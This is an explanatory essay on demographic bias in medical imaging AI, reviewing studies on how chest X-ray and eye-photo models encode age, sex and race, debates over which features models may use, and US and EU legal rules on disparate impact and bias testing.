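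Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. They measured how well each model's representation revealed age, sex and race, and how much its rate of missed illness differed between groups. The two measures were correlated, at 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no disease and 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs. This does not show that one caused the other, since the models also differed in their training methods and settings.

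Methods that discourage a model from using demographic information closed many of these gaps at the original hospital in Boston, with little loss of AUC, but the improvement often did not carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness in Boston with its fairness on outside data for 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak.

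A hospital therefore cannot choose a model for its patients by picking the one that was fairest where it was built. Picking the model whose representation revealed the least about patients' demographics worked better on average across 42 comparisons. The paper reports very small p-values for this result, but they seem to come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same 42 comparisons as separate evidence, which would overstate the result's certainty.

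Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what removing a learned feature achieves. In one of them, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed from each representation the information a linear model could use to predict race. Race had been easy to predict, with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the AUC for detecting disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for detecting disease 12 times as much. How well the models detected disease differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, and removing race together with the heart conditions that correlate with it did not narrow this gap.

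Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed age, sex and race together from the representations of two models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then measured how often a classifier built on each model labeled ill patients as healthy. The table shows how many percentage points higher that rate was than in the comparison group.

| Patients | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
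|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black (compared with white) | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The age gaps clearly narrowed, although in BiomedCLIP the oldest patients went from slightly better off than the comparison group to slightly worse off. The evidence on race is weaker. There were only three training runs, and the change for Black patients in BiomedCLIP was within the margin of error.

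The difference between the two studies may come largely from what they measured. Kim and colleagues calculated an AUC within each group, which depends only on how a model ranks patients of the same race. If a model uses race to lower every Black patient's score by the same amount, the ranking among Black patients and their AUC stay the same, but more of them fall below the threshold for treatment. Askari and Golnari used a threshold, so they could detect such a shift.

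### Shortcut or biology

When removing a characteristic does make a model less accurate, the loss has two possible explanations. The model may have used age as a shortcut to glaucoma, because older people have it more often. Or ageing and glaucoma may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing the signs of age also removes signs of disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a test to separate them:

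1. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither characteristic predicts the disease any longer.
2. Retrain the classifier on these pairs, remove age and sex from the representation, and measure the loss of accuracy.
3. Subtract the loss that follows from removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

A loss in AUC that remains after matching points to shared biology, while one that disappears points to a shortcut. Sharma applied the test to six models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by as much as 0.09. After matching, no loss was larger than 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. One eye dataset had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age.

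On this evidence, the models used age and sex as shortcuts, but the shortcuts may still be acceptable. Glaucoma is more common in older people, and a doctor may reasonably consider a patient's age when an image is doubtful. Sharma calls the shortcut a fairness problem because it would make a model flag healthy older people too often. Someone more concerned about missed cases could keep the feature given the same result.

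### Four positions

One proposal is to let a model use only features that are causally connected to the outcome, because such connections tend to hold when conditions change. The rule also allows for differences between diseases. Yang and colleagues suggest that where a characteristic affects a disease, as sex does in breast cancer, a model should rely on it to the extent of its true effect. Taken literally, though, the rule would exclude diagnosis from images, because a cloudy patch on an X-ray is a result of pneumonia, not a cause. Developers also rarely know the causes and can seldom identify them from fixed data. A defender can answer that the rule only needs to separate effects of the disease itself, like the cloudy patch, from effects of how a hospital works, like a chest tube, which doctors can often do without a complete theory of causes. That distinction still would not settle the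 asthma case, where the answer depends on what decision the model is for.

Others would forbid models from using protected characteristics, such as race and sex, or features that stand in for them (proxies). The case for a ban is strongest where nobody could notice the harm. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell. But almost anything can be a proxy. Heart failure is correlated with race in Kim and colleagues' data, and a model that ignored heart failure would be worse at reading X-rays for everyone. A partial ban can still be useful. Yang and colleagues found that models containing less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals, even though none was free of it.

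A patient might reasonably prefer a third rule, which allows any feature that helps the people affected. Yang and colleagues note that forcing error rates to be equal can make a model worse for every group, which is hard to defend to someone whose illness it misses. But a feature can help on average and still harm some patients. Suppose it cuts the share of missed cases from 10% to 8% for nine tenths of patients but doubles it to 20% for the rest. The average still falls, to 9.2%. Supporters of the rule can require a benefit for every group, and can give the people affected a say in what counts as a benefit. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers, users and others with different interests should each write stress tests. Small groups may still have too few cases to show whether a feature helps them.

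The fourth position is to ignore features and judge outcomes. Gichoya and colleagues write that a model's ability to predict race is not in itself what matters. Judging outcomes works even when nobody knows what features a model has, but it requires a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures conflict. Yang and colleagues found that models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, meaning that a predicted risk of 30% was less likely to be equally accurate for each group. For age, the correlation between the gap in error rates and the gap in calibration was −0.85. A gap can also close because the better-off group gets worse care, and the recorded outcome may be a poor measure, as health costs were a poor measure of illness. One response is to choose the fairness measure by asking which mistake would hurt patients most, and to publish the rate for each group instead of only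 the difference. The choice is still a value judgement, but other people can see it and dispute it.

These positions conflict less in practice than in principle, because someone who cares only about outcomes still has to predict them at hospitals where the model is untested, and knowing which features the model uses can help with that.

### Why a list of forbidden features fails

When a model used 46 findings chosen by clinicians, a committee could review them one by one. A large network may have millions of features, most of which don't match any word people use. Reviewing a million features at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and retraining the model would make the list out of date.

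The list would also miss features that are harmless on their own but not together. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, each of which identifies a patient's group correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. No reviewer would object to any one of them, yet a majority vote among all 1,000 identifies the group correctly about 90% of the time. The race signal in X-rays appears to be similarly spread out, since Gichoya and colleagues found that removing any one part of the image made little difference to how well a model could identify race.

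There is also no single correct list of features to review. In the example of size and brightness, one description of the photographs has brightness as a separate feature, which a committee could forbid. The other has only two mixtures of size and brightness, so the committee would have to either forbid both mixtures, and lose size as well, or allow both.

Mathematically removing a named characteristic avoids some of these difficulties, but the removal is usually incomplete. After Kim and colleagues removed everything a linear model could use to predict race, a small nonlinear network could still predict it with an AUC of 0.91. Sharma found the same for age. Correcting a model's outputs also has limits. Matton and colleagues proved that the best way to average out a feature depends on the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

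Specifying how a model must behave is more practical than specifying which features it may use. A hospital can require that a model miss illness no more often in one group than in another, or that its answers stay the same when an irrelevant mark is added to an image. The hospital can test both without knowing how the model represents anything, but the first test requires records of each patient's race, age or sex.

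### What the law requires

US disparate-impact rules apply first to the outcomes of a selection method and only then to the features it uses. If an employer's method rejects one racial group much more often than another, the employer has to show that the method is related to the job and necessary, whether or not anyone meant to discriminate. An employer that shows this can still lose if a less discriminatory method would work as well.

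*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a common screening test, the four-fifths rule, which flags a method when one group's rate of favourable results is less than about 80% of another's. A program that selects 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants passes, because 42 is 84% of 50. The review reports that the rule was applied to four models that predicted which of 112,077 patients would return to hospital after bowel surgery. All four passed for Black patients compared with white patients. Their error rates still differed significantly between racial groups, which the rule does not detect because it compares only how often each group gets a favourable prediction.

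Federal enforcement has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told US agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in which Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule for employment into law. The same Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, which rules out one of the simplest ways to equalise a hiring model's results. For medical software, Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical models on outside data.

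Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine, to examine their training data for biases that could endanger health, violate fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take steps to prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, but the Act does not list features that models may not use.

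These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the package moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

The amendments also address how European privacy law hinders fairness testing by restricting the use of sensitive data such as race. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but only where it is "strictly necessary", as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The EU's data-protection bodies raised concerns about the extension while it was under discussion, according to a briefing on Mondaq.

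Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias. Organisations may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must keep the data secure, limit its reuse, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. But a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at the next, so the correction may never be finished, and developers who have deleted data on patients' race may have to collect it again for each new check.
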